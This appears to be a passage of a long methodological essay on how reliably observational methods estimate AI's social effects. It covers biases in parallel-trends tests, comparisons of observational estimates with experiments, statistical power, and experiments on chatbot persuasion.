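Suppose a study has one estimate from before the event and one from after it, both equally precise, and the true effect is zero. If the groups are drifting apart at a steady rate, the drift is the same size in both estimates. A test with a 50 percent chance of detecting the drift before the event therefore also has a 50 percent chance of finding a false effect afterwards, instead of the usual 5 percent.

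For 12 published economics papers, Roth calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a drift that steep would have produced a bias larger than the paper's whole estimated effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time.

Discarding studies that fail the test can leave a more biased set. Suppose that employment in exposed occupations is falling by 2 points a year relative to other occupations, for reasons unrelated to AI. Measured against the year before the launch, the gap should be +2 a year earlier and −2 a year later. If, by chance, the survey puts exposed employment 1 point too high in the year before the launch, the earlier gap shrinks to +1, which looks more like parallel trends, and the later one grows to −3. The same error makes the study more likely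 to pass and increases the decline wrongly attributed to AI. In most of the 12 papers, the bias was larger among simulated datasets that passed the test than among all simulated datasets.

Among young American workers, the difference in earlier employment trends is clear without a statistical test. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its old level by November 2022. The researchers argue that if the fall had only reversed the pandemic boom, it would have stopped there.

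However, the decline did not speed up, on average, after ChatGPT came out. The 13 points before the launch took a little over two years, or nearly half a point a month, and the 17 points after it took 43 months, or 0.4 points a month. If the decline would otherwise have stopped at the old level, something new must have kept it going, and AI is an obvious candidate. But the launch need not have changed anything if the decline was part of a longer trend, such as employers hiring fewer beginners once their staff worked from home.

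### Putting bounds on the violation

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) offers an alternative to a pass-or-fail test. It uses how far the groups diverged before the treatment to limit how far they could have diverged afterward without it. In the most common version, the analyst assumes that this divergence in any period after the treatment was at most M times the largest divergence in any period before it.

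In an invented example, the employment gap between exposed and less exposed occupations never changed by more than 2 points in a year before the launch, and it widened by 6 points in the year after. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds are:

| M | Divergence allowed without AI | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −6 |
| 1 | up to 2 points either way | −8 to −4 |
| 2 | up to 4 points either way | −10 to −2 |
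| 3 | up to 6 points either way | −12 to 0 |

Setting M to 0 means assuming parallel trends. The effect remains negative until M reaches 3, the "breakdown value". Someone who doubts the result would have to believe that the groups diverged three times as fast as they ever had before, for reasons unrelated to AI.

The allowance grows each year. If the gap reaches 12 points after three years, M = 1 allows 3 × 2 = 6 points of divergence, so the effect lies between −18 and −6. The breakdown value is then only 2, even though the gap is twice as large.

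A confidence interval built this way must also allow for sampling error. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, a 2022 review of the field, notes that these intervals tend to widen when the earlier trends are uncertain. By contrast, noisy data make it easier for a study to pass the usual test.

In the ADP figures, the gap moved by an average of about 5.5 points a year between mid-2020 and the launch, so the largest yearly change was at least that big. By a rough calculation, M = 1 would allow about 20 points of divergence without AI over the 3.6 years since the launch, more than the 18 points observed. The breakdown value is therefore below 1. An analyst could object that the pandemic years were exceptional and should count for less. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to let researchers weight earlier periods differently, but they must then justify the weights.

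Low breakdown values also occur outside employment research. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which examines how Google's AI search affected discussion on Reddit, reports values of 0.3 for the number of daily comments and 0.5 for the number of commenters. The effect on comments could be zero if the later divergence was only about a third as large as the biggest earlier one.

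### Unemployment and earnings in all age groups

Studies of other outcomes can find little effect even if the ADP results are right. If firms stop replacing the young people who leave, employment of the young falls, but nobody loses a job and pay need not change. The effect on total employment would also be small. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the ADP figures every month, puts 22- to 25-year-olds at 7.4 percent of employment in its sample, so a 19 percent shortfall in that group would lower the total by only 1.4 percent.

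Chen and colleagues used the Current Population Survey from 2010 to August 2025 to compare workers of all ages in occupations above and below the median in exposure to AI. With plain difference-in-differences, they estimated that ChatGPT raised unemployment in the more exposed occupations by 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups had clearly been on different trends before the launch. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison occupations to match the more exposed occupations' earlier trend, cut the estimate to 0.2 points. Most of the apparent effect on unemployment therefore came from the choice of comparison.

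The same study found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about $89, in 2010 prices. This may be partly due to a change in how the survey records very high earnings. Until April 2024 it recorded them all as $2,884 a week, and it then switched to the average among the top 3 percent of earners. If that average is higher, recorded pay would have jumped most in well-paid occupations, which tend to be exposed ones. The clearest rise in exposed occupations' earnings came in 2024 and 2025, around the time of this change.

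### Danish firms that did and did not adopt chatbots

Exposure scores can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, across 7,000 workplaces, to government records of pay and hours.

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently from those who did not. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the margins of error ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent. Even daily users showed no gain or loss. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to better-paid work, but too few had moved to affect the average.

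Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If chatbots were replacing beginners at the firms that adopted them, their employment should have fallen more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, but it has limits. Firms chose whether to encourage chatbot use, and those that did might have hired more if they hadn't. About 40 percent of workers used chatbots even where their employer didn't encourage it, so the study compares more use with less. The records also end in December 2024. Since then, much of the shortfall in the ADP data has built up, and AI systems have become far more capable of working alone.

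American evidence on firms that adopted AI suggests the opposite. Frank and colleagues describe a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists employed fewer juniors, relative to other firms, from 2023. But these firms are unusual, and junior employment in the study had already begun to lag behind senior employment in mid-2022.

AI has probably contributed to the shortfall since 2024, because the gap has kept growing even as interest rates have fallen, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. The evidence does not support attributing the full 19 percent to AI, and it cannot rule out a contribution close to zero.

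### Data that would separate the explanations

Frank and colleagues call for records that link workers to firms and show when each firm started using AI. Researchers could then compare how many beginners were hired in the same occupation and month by firms that adopted AI early and firms that adopted it late. Interest rates and the quality of new graduates would affect both groups alike, unless the groups also differed in other ways. The records would need to count new hires by age, because the number of young employees shrinks in any hiring freeze.

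Researchers could test the interest rate explanation with older payroll records, because the Federal Reserve also raised rates from 2004 to 2006 and from 2015 to 2018, before chatbots could do office work. If young workers in today's exposed occupations also fell behind in those years, interest rates would be a much more credible cause, and if they didn't, a much less credible one. The longest ADP series in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* starts in 2018, too late for this placebo test.

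Exposure scores that change over time would also help. Chen and colleagues describe one by Dominski and Lee, in which the exposed share of customer service work rises from about 50 percent for early language models to over 80 percent for later ones. AI should reduce hiring in each occupation only after models can do its tasks, and those dates differ between occupations. Interest rates, which are set nationally, would not produce the same sequence of declines. Researchers could then compare many dates instead of relying on November 2022, although employers who anticipate what AI will do could still change their hiring before models can do the work.

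## How often do observational methods match the results of experiments?

The dispute over young workers is hard to settle because nobody knows the true effect. Researchers can test an observational method more directly when an experiment has already estimated the effect. In a within-study comparison, they set aside the experiment's control group and estimate the effect again by comparing the treated people with others who went untreated for reasons other than random assignment. Apart from chance error, the difference between the two estimates is the observational method's bias.

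### Job training in the 1970s

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of observational and experimental estimates in 1986. As Imbens and Xu recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), LaLonde used an American program that trained people with very poor job prospects, such as high school dropouts and ex-offenders. In the experiment, the program raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the standard adjustments of the time, including difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, so a helpful program would have looked harmful. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with about $14,000 for the men in one survey and $19,000 for those in the other.

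In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They kept only the trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record, and compared them with surveyed men who had similar propensity scores (the estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given a person's recorded characteristics). Their estimates came close to the experimental result of $1,794 for this subgroup.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods. With one survey, several estimates again landed near the experiment's $1,794. With the other, they ranged from $4 to $2,420, and all of them turned negative after Imbens and Xu dropped people who had no good match. In a placebo test, every method found a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings with both surveys, even though the training had not yet begun. The close match in the first survey may therefore have been luck. Without the experiment, a researcher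 could not have known which survey gave the better answer, but the placebo test would have been a reason to distrust both.

### Designs with less bias

In *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021), Zurovac, Cook and colleagues combined 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them about academic achievement. They looked at whether each observational estimate used an earlier measurement of the outcome, a comparison group from the same local area, and a fairly rich set of other characteristics. The table gives the bias in standard deviations of the outcome.

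| Design | Average bias | Spread of the bias (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | −0.34 | 0.55 |
| Earlier outcome only | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Each row covers different studies, so part of the improvement may come from their subject matter. Predictions for future studies are also less certain than the last row suggests. Zurovac and colleagues estimate that a study with all three features has a 99 percent chance of a bias below 0.1 standard deviations under one statistical model and a 69 percent chance under a more conservative one.

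Studies of AI can often use earlier outcomes, such as past earnings. A good local comparison group is harder to find, because where everyone can use a chatbot, those who don't use one have usually chosen not to.

### The Facebook advertising experiments

The largest test of user-level adjustment comes from advertising. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States, with a median of about 7.4 million users per experiment. In a typical experiment, Facebook randomly kept 10 percent of the target audience from seeing the ad. About three quarters of the other 90 percent saw it at least once.

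The researchers set the control group aside and compared users who saw the ad with users who could have seen it but didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features per user, including age, interests, recent activity, past purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond. They used two methods:

- **Propensity score matching** sorts users into 100 groups by their estimated probability of seeing the ad, and compares those who did and didn't see it within each group.
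- **Double machine learning** adds a second model, which predicts what each user would have done without the ad. It corrects those predictions using its errors on users who didn't see the ad, giving more weight to those who most resemble the users who did. It makes each prediction with models trained on other users, so that the models cannot simply memorize the answers.

The results are in terms of lift. If 100 of the people who saw an ad would have bought the product anyway and the ad persuades another five, the lift is 5 percent.

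| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Many experiments measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 results to compare. Double machine learning differed from the experiment by a statistically significant amount in 75 percent of them, and matching in 89 percent. Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison did about four times in five, but it removed at least half of the error in only somewhat more than half of the cases. An advertiser could not correct the remaining error by dividing every estimate by three or five, because the size of the error varied greatly between campaigns and some estimates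 were far too low.

### Why 5,000 features were not enough

Each time Facebook has space for an ad, it holds an auction. The winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad, and a prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants. The people who see an ad for hiking boots therefore tend to be those who were already likely to buy them.

Suppose two users have identical records on the Sunday before a campaign, when the researchers' data captured most of the features. On Wednesday one of them starts looking at boots online, and Facebook raises its prediction that she will buy. She sees the ad on Thursday and on Friday buys boots she would have bought anyway. The other user sees no ad and buys nothing. An analyst who matches the two on Sunday's records will credit the ad with the sale.

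To remove this bias, the analyst would need to know the inputs to each auction when it ran. Advertising platforms typically don't keep those records, and Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day. Gordon and colleagues therefore believe the problem is more with the data than with the statistical models.

Even complete records would help only if chance partly determined who saw the ad. If the records predicted exposure perfectly, no two people with the same record would differ in exposure, so there would be nobody to compare. Some chance does remain. A suitable user can miss an ad because the advertiser's daily budget has run out or because the user stops scrolling too soon.

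Selection can be severe even without a platform's predictions, because people's searches reveal their intentions. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) describes how eBay believed that its ads on Google's search pages were bringing in extra sales. When eBay stopped the ads in a sample of cities, the estimated return on the spending was −63 percent. Most shoppers who would have clicked the ads easily found eBay's unpaid links instead.

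A chatbot that adapts its replies to each user creates a similar problem. Someone already drifting toward a conspiracy theory will ask different questions and get different answers, so comparing people who received different answers would mix the chatbot's influence with the drift. Chatbot developers are better placed than advertising platforms to separate the two, because a conversation log can contain most of what the system was responding to, but outsiders rarely have these logs.

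### Can a friend's post make people share a link?

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) also studied Facebook and got much better results from adjustment. They measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. Friends have similar interests, so they often share the same links without influencing each other. In the experiment, Facebook hid a random selection of friends' links. People shared a friend's link 0.130 percent of the time when they saw it and 0.019 percent of the time when Facebook had hidden it, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

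| Observational estimate, adjusted for | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | about 22 |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All 3,719 variables | 7.4 |

The full adjustment removed 97 percent of the bias, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Most of the improvement came from one well-chosen variable, how often the person had shared links from that website in the previous six months.

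That variable is uninformative when hardly anyone has shared links from the website before. For the least popular fifth of websites, every observational estimate remained badly biased, and Eckles and Bakshy warn that studies of new behaviors face the same difficulty. Research on AI often concerns new behaviors, such as asking chatbots for medical advice, for which analysts lack the long history they can adjust for when studying workers' earnings.

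This success also looks more different from the advertising results than it is, because the effect was so large. The experimental lift was 579 percent, and the fully adjusted estimate was 644 percent. The gap of 65 percentage points, some of which may be chance, matters little for an effect this large, but an error of that size would obscure a typical advertising lift of 5 to 29 percent.

### Testing methods that follow change over time

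These results do not apply directly to interrupted time series, difference-in-differences or synthetic control. Those methods also use outcomes from before the treatment, so constant differences are less likely to bias them than differences that change over time.

In LaLonde's data, the average earnings of the trainees Dehejia and Wahba studied fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1975, while the surveyed men's earnings hardly changed. People often enter training after an unusually bad year, and their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without it. A difference-in-differences estimate that uses the bad year as its baseline includes that recovery in the program's effect. The same problem arises when a firm adopts AI because its sales have slumped.

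In 2008, Oregon randomly selected which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (2019) used this experiment to check what an interrupted time series would have found without a control group. It concludes that the design is much more vulnerable to confounding than researchers often acknowledge and can produce misleading results.

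The same experiment provides a looser check on studies that use policy changes as natural experiments. *The Effect of Medicaid on Crime*, by Finkelstein, Miller and Baicker, found no statistically significant effect of Medicaid on criminal charges or convictions, and its confidence intervals excluded most earlier quasi-experimental estimates of how much Medicaid reduces crime. This is weaker evidence of bias than a within-study comparison, because Medicaid may affect crime differently in other places and among other people.

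Natural experiments match experimental results better when something close to chance decides who gets the treatment. The Incidental Economist's *Instrumental Variables vs. Randomized Trial* discusses a 2008 review by Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong. In that review, the four observational studies that came close to experimental results all relied on such quasi-random variation, and three of them compared people just above and just below a cutoff for receiving the treatment. This gives some support to studies of outages and bans, but a cutoff study compares many people on each side, whereas Italy's ChatGPT ban affected one country once.

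A fair test of synthetic control would need an experiment that randomized whole places, as eBay's did, and a long record of earlier outcomes in those places. Analysts could build a synthetic version of each treated city from places outside the experiment and compare the resulting estimate with the experimental one. Even without such a test, disagreement between methods shows that some must be wrong. For example, estimates of the fall in California's cigarette sales ranged from 16 to 27 packs per person, so at least one is off by 5.5 packs or more.

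### Why more data cannot remove bias

An estimate can be wrong because of noise, which is chance variation in who is in the data, or because of bias, which comes from the comparison itself. A larger sample reduces noise but not bias, because adding more badly matched pairs does not improve the matching.

Analysts could subtract a bias if they knew its size, so *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the bias varies from study to study. It uses 44 randomized trials of development programs with incomplete take-up, and compares people who took up each program with people who didn't, much as Gordon and colleagues did with ads. With double machine learning, the average bias was −0.047 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its spread across studies was 0.161.

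*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, quotes two reviews from medicine in which observational studies did not consistently overestimate treatment effects compared with randomized trials. Individual studies can still be far off if their errors go in both directions and cancel out on average.

Bernard and colleagues add the uncertainty about bias to the usual standard error:

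total uncertainty = √(noise² + uncertainty about bias²)

The second term is 0.165, slightly more than 0.161, because the average bias is an estimate. The table shows how large an estimate must be, in standard deviations, to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. It assumes that half the people in the study receive the treatment.

| People in the study | Experiment | Observational study |
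|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.32 |

The values in the observational column cannot fall below about 0.32, no matter how many people are in the data. By this measure, an experiment with 148 people is as informative as an observational study of unlimited size. The adjustment is large, but ordinary margins of error were clearly too narrow. The usual 95 percent intervals contained the experimental estimate only 70 percent of the time, while the wider intervals contained it 94 percent of the time.

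This floor depends on the method and the subject. Bernard and colleagues tested only comparisons of people at one point in time, so their figure does not apply to difference-in-differences or synthetic control. Zurovac and colleagues found a spread of 0.06 for the best designs, which would put the floor at about 0.12.

Many effects that matter for society would be smaller than either figure. If a chatbot moved one user in a hundred from "no" to "yes" on a question that divides people evenly, the change would be 0.02 standard deviations. In a comparison of 50 million users with 50 million non-users, the noise would be about 0.0002, a hundredth of the effect. But a typical bias in the trials that Bernard and colleagues studied would be eight times as large as the effect.

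## How small an effect could these methods detect?

In a comparison of 100 million separate people, chance variation is negligible and bias is the main worry. Most studies of AI's effect on society have far fewer independent observations. Their outcomes are often averages for whole states or countries, and a ban or an early release may affect only one of those places. Chance variation can then hide an important effect, even if the comparison is unbiased.

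### The minimum detectable effect

Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed describing a study's statistical power by the smallest true effect that the study has a good chance of detecting. That chance is usually set at 80 percent.

The number depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces one that large only 5 percent of the time. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short of the threshold, and the power would be 50 percent. For 80 percent power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because an estimate has an 80 percent chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth. Therefore

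minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

Bloom's example gives 2.49 instead of 2.8 because it uses a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. That makes sense for a training program that is supposed to raise earnings. Researchers studying AI usually want to know about harm as well as benefit, so they need a two-sided test.

An estimate can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that any estimate above about 70 percent of the minimum detectable effect will be significant. A study can also detect true effects below that threshold, but it will usually miss them.

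For a comparison of two groups, World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(1/treated units + 1/comparison units)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across units, after the analyst has removed whatever other data can predict. In a difference-in-differences study, it measures how much the units' changes differ from one another.

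With 25 treated and 25 comparison states, the formula gives 2.8 × √(2/25) = 0.79 standard deviations. Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, also get about 0.8 and call this the best case, with an even split and a policy assigned completely at random. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect that large would lift a state from the middle of the ranking to about eleventh place. An analyst studying only rural states might have 12 or 13 on each side and could detect only effects above roughly 1.2 standard deviations.

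The split between the groups matters little until it becomes extreme. Bloom calculated that a 70/30 split raises the minimum detectable effect by only 9 percent compared with an even split. But if one state bans a chatbot and the other 49 do not, the minimum detectable effect rises to 2.8 standard deviations.

Dividing the states into counties does not solve the problem, because counties in the same state share its economy and politics, and a statewide treatment reaches them all at the same time. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences* (2026) analyzes state minimum wages using hundreds of county observations. It still estimates that it would need the equivalent of about 1,130 states for 80 percent power to detect the difference it studies, between two ways of averaging the data.

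### Planting known effects in real data

The formula assumes that units vary independently and that their noise follows a bell curve. Real records often violate these assumptions, so researchers also test the methods by adding an artificial effect to real data and counting how often each method detects it.

Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, did this with opioid death rates in the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016. In each simulation they picked 1, 5, 15 or 30 states at random, gave each an imaginary law with a random start date, and changed the state's death rates after that date by a known amount. They generated 5,000 datasets for each set of conditions. Because they picked the states at random, the imaginary laws had no confounders, so the results show how the methods perform in favorable circumstances.

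| True change in the death rate | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4–11% in linear models |
| 15% | No higher than 50% in any model |
| 25%, with 30 treated states | 27–40% with the standard two-way fixed-effects regression, 73–81% with the best model |

A 5 percent change here means about 700 deaths nationwide, so an important effect can still be very hard to detect. Even a study with no information would report a statistically significant change in the right direction 2.5 percent of the time.

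Griffin and colleagues calculated these figures after correcting every model to have the same rate of false positives. When the law had no effect, the standard regression without a correction still found one up to 67 percent of the time, because the basic margin of error ignores the autocorrelation in the death rates. The usual remedy, which allows for correlation within each state's record, lowered the rate to between 9 and 17 percent when at least five states had the law. The best model used each state's death rate in one year to predict the next. With at least five such states, its false positive rate was 4 to 6 percent without any correction.

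Weighting states by population caused a different problem. In the standard regression, it pushed estimates of small effects upward, on average by more than the size of the effect. A law that cut deaths by 5 percent would have seemed to make no difference, and one that raised them by 5 percent would have seemed about twice as harmful as it was.

In these simulations, each law's effect either appeared at once or grew steadily over three years, and then stayed constant. AI's effects may be less regular. Podcasters' use of "delve", for example, rose after ChatGPT's launch and later fell below where it would otherwise have been. *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations* (Griswold, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data to compare seven methods on effects that built up, faded, were temporary or varied inconsistently. No method was best for every kind of effect.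 Augmented synthetic control had less bias when effects faded, but its estimates were noisier. Difference-in-differences methods performed poorly when an effect changed direction. Models that predict each year from the last, which had done best in the earlier simulations, gave less noisy estimates but understated their uncertainty.

The right method depends on how the effect will develop, which nobody knows in advance for a new AI system. Trying all seven methods and reporting the most striking result would only add false positives.

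Stewart and colleagues examined even smaller datasets, with as few as six comparison units. They fitted a model to real records, generated new data from it with a true effect of zero, and measured how much the estimates varied. The table shows their results for synthetic difference-in-differences on data modeled on state wages. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.8, and both are in standard deviations of the outcome across states.

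| Treated units | Comparison units | Periods before + after | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 + 1 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 + 1 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 40 | 15 + 5 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 + 10 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 15 + 5 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Adding comparison units helped a little, and a longer record helped more, though not beyond 20 periods. The largest gain came from having ten treated units instead of one, but studies of national bans rarely have that many.

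Bias was usually below 0.1 standard deviations, which is small compared with a standard error of 0.45. In a second set of simulations, modeled on soda drinking among high school students, the bias did not shrink as the number of units grew. With 25 treated and 40 comparison units, the bias was −0.09, nearly as large as the standard error of 0.11.

The margins of error were also unreliable in the smallest samples. With one treated unit and six comparison units, the 95 percent intervals from synthetic difference-in-differences contained the true effect only about 87 percent of the time, so the method would report a false effect in about 13 percent of studies. With augmented synthetic control, by contrast, no effect could be significant with only six periods, however large, because of the lower limit on the method's p-value. Stewart and colleagues found that its intervals worked properly with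 20 or more periods.

Protecting against differing trends can also reduce precision. When the trends were parallel, the standard error of synthetic difference-in-differences was up to 1.5 times that of ordinary difference-in-differences.

### How far can a chatbot move opinions?

Whether these thresholds are low enough depends on how large AI's effects are. Experiments give some idea of the size of its effects on political opinions, because researchers can choose at random who talks to a chatbot.

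Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Donald Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

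*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive and different instructions up to 27 percent, but where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. According to Waldron, the version most optimized for persuasion produced a 25-point shift among people who had disagreed with it.

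Newer models are also more persuasive than campaign ads shown in the same experiment. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations, chatbots outperformed expert human persuaders who had strong incentives to win.

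These experiments can detect much smaller effects than a comparison of states can. The standard error of the 20-point estimate was 0.9 points, so an effect of about 2.5 points would have been detectable.

Everyday chatbot conversations probably have smaller effects than those in these experiments, where the chatbots had instructions to persuade. Chen, Kalla and Le also measured opinions immediately after the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and its effects in real political settings are unclear.

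A study of history summaries comes closer to ordinary use. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia entries and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had not been told to persuade anyone. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that readers of the AI summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events. Karell suggested that such effects could add up if people often use chatbots for factual information.

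### A one-point shift among chatbot users

Suppose that half of the American states, chosen by chance, get a chatbot and the rest do not. In the states that get it, 30 percent of people use it, and it persuades one user in a hundred to support some policy. Support among users rises by 1 percentage point, but the state average rises by only

0.3 × 1 = 0.3 points

In a country of 200 million adults, half of them in states with the chatbot, that would be 300,000 changed minds.

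Suppose also that support varies between states with a standard deviation of 2 points, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The standard error is then 2 × √(2/25) = 0.57 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.57 = 1.6 points, more than five times the true effect. Dividing by the share of people who use the chatbot gives a minimum detectable effect on users of 1.6/0.3, or about 5.3 points.

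The study would have about 8 percent power. The true effect is 0.3/0.57 = 0.53 standard errors, so an estimate has to exceed it by 1.43 standard errors to be significantly positive, which happens 7.6 percent of the time. Another 0.6 percent of estimates would be significant in the wrong direction.

Such a study could still detect the effect of a chatbot that lobbied its users. If everyone who used it shifted as much as the participants in the minimum wage experiment, and the shift lasted, the state average would change by 0.3 × 13.6 = 4.1 points, well above the study's detection threshold of 1.6 points.

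### Why significant estimates are too large

If the study in the example finds a significant positive effect, its estimate must be at least 3.7 times the true effect. The true effect is 0.3 points, but an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 0.57 = 1.1 points to be significant.

Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend that researchers in this situation calculate the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign and the average factor by which significant estimates exaggerate the effect. In the example, about one significant estimate in 13 has the wrong sign, and the average exaggeration is a factor of about 4.5. Both errors get rapidly worse as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a case from Gelman and Carlin with 6 percent power, in which significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24 percent had the wrong sign.

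*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration always grows as power falls, and that when power is below 50 percent, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true effect less often than their stated confidence level. In the example, only about 62 percent of the 95 percent intervals around significant estimates would contain the true effect of 0.3 points.

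Calculating these quantities requires assuming a true effect, and Gelman and Carlin acknowledge that finding a plausible value is the biggest difficulty. Their 2014 paper recommended the calculations forcefully, but Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has since described them as mainly rhetorical and not something he would use in practice. The calculations can show that an estimate is implausible, though they can't correct it. If a study of states implied that ordinary chatbot use had moved every user by 15 points, chance or bias would be a better explanation than the chatbot, because many experiments found smaller effects even when chatbots were trying to persuade.

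Careful research designs can make exaggeration worse. *Unconfounded but Inflated Causal Estimates* (Bagilet and Zabrocki, 2022) explains that natural experiments avoid confounding by using only a small part of the variation in the data, which reduces power. In its simulation of factory closures and birth weights, significant estimates were much too large when few observations were affected by a closure, even with 120,000 observations in all. An instrument that only weakly affects exposure, such as a chatbot ban that most people evade, has the same problem. In some of the paper's simulations, significant estimates from a weak instrument were further from the truth on average than those from a confounded comparison.

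Low statistical power is common. Bagilet and Zabrocki cite a 2017 review by John Ioannidis and colleagues, which found that median power was no more than 18 percent across a wide range of economic research. The studies of AI in earlier sections may also have low power. In the longer study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, for example, only one of the four weekly falls in programmers' output was statistically significant. Chance could produce this pattern even if the true effect were the same every week.

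Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence that any effect exists. Suppose that half of the effects researchers look for are real, and that they have 8 percent power to detect each one. For every eight real effects they find, they will report five that don't exist, and searching many outcomes at once adds more false positives.

### Data that would lower the threshold

Adding states would be the simplest remedy in the example, but the study would need about 700 in each group to detect an effect of 0.3 points. Waiting for more people to use the chatbot would help somewhat. If use doubled to 60 percent and the effect on each user stayed the same, the average effect would rise to 0.6 points, but the power would still be only about 19 percent.

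Polling more people in each state has a limited benefit. If each state's figure comes from a poll of 1,000 people, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with 2 points for the total variation. Removing sampling error would still leave a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, because variances add and 2² − 1.6² is about 1.2². The minimum detectable effect would fall from 1.6 points to about 1.0, which is still more than three times the true effect.

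Longer series help if a state's past predicts its future. An analyst who knows that support in Ohio has been rising steadily can subtract the expected rise, leaving less unexplained variation. To detect an effect of 0.3 points with 50 states, the analyst would have to predict about 96 percent of the variance, reducing the standard deviation from 2 points to less than 0.4. This might be possible for a stable outcome with decades of accurate records, such as employment in a large occupation. It is unlikely for opinions that change with every news cycle, and adding earlier years helps less once they are too old to predict the present well.

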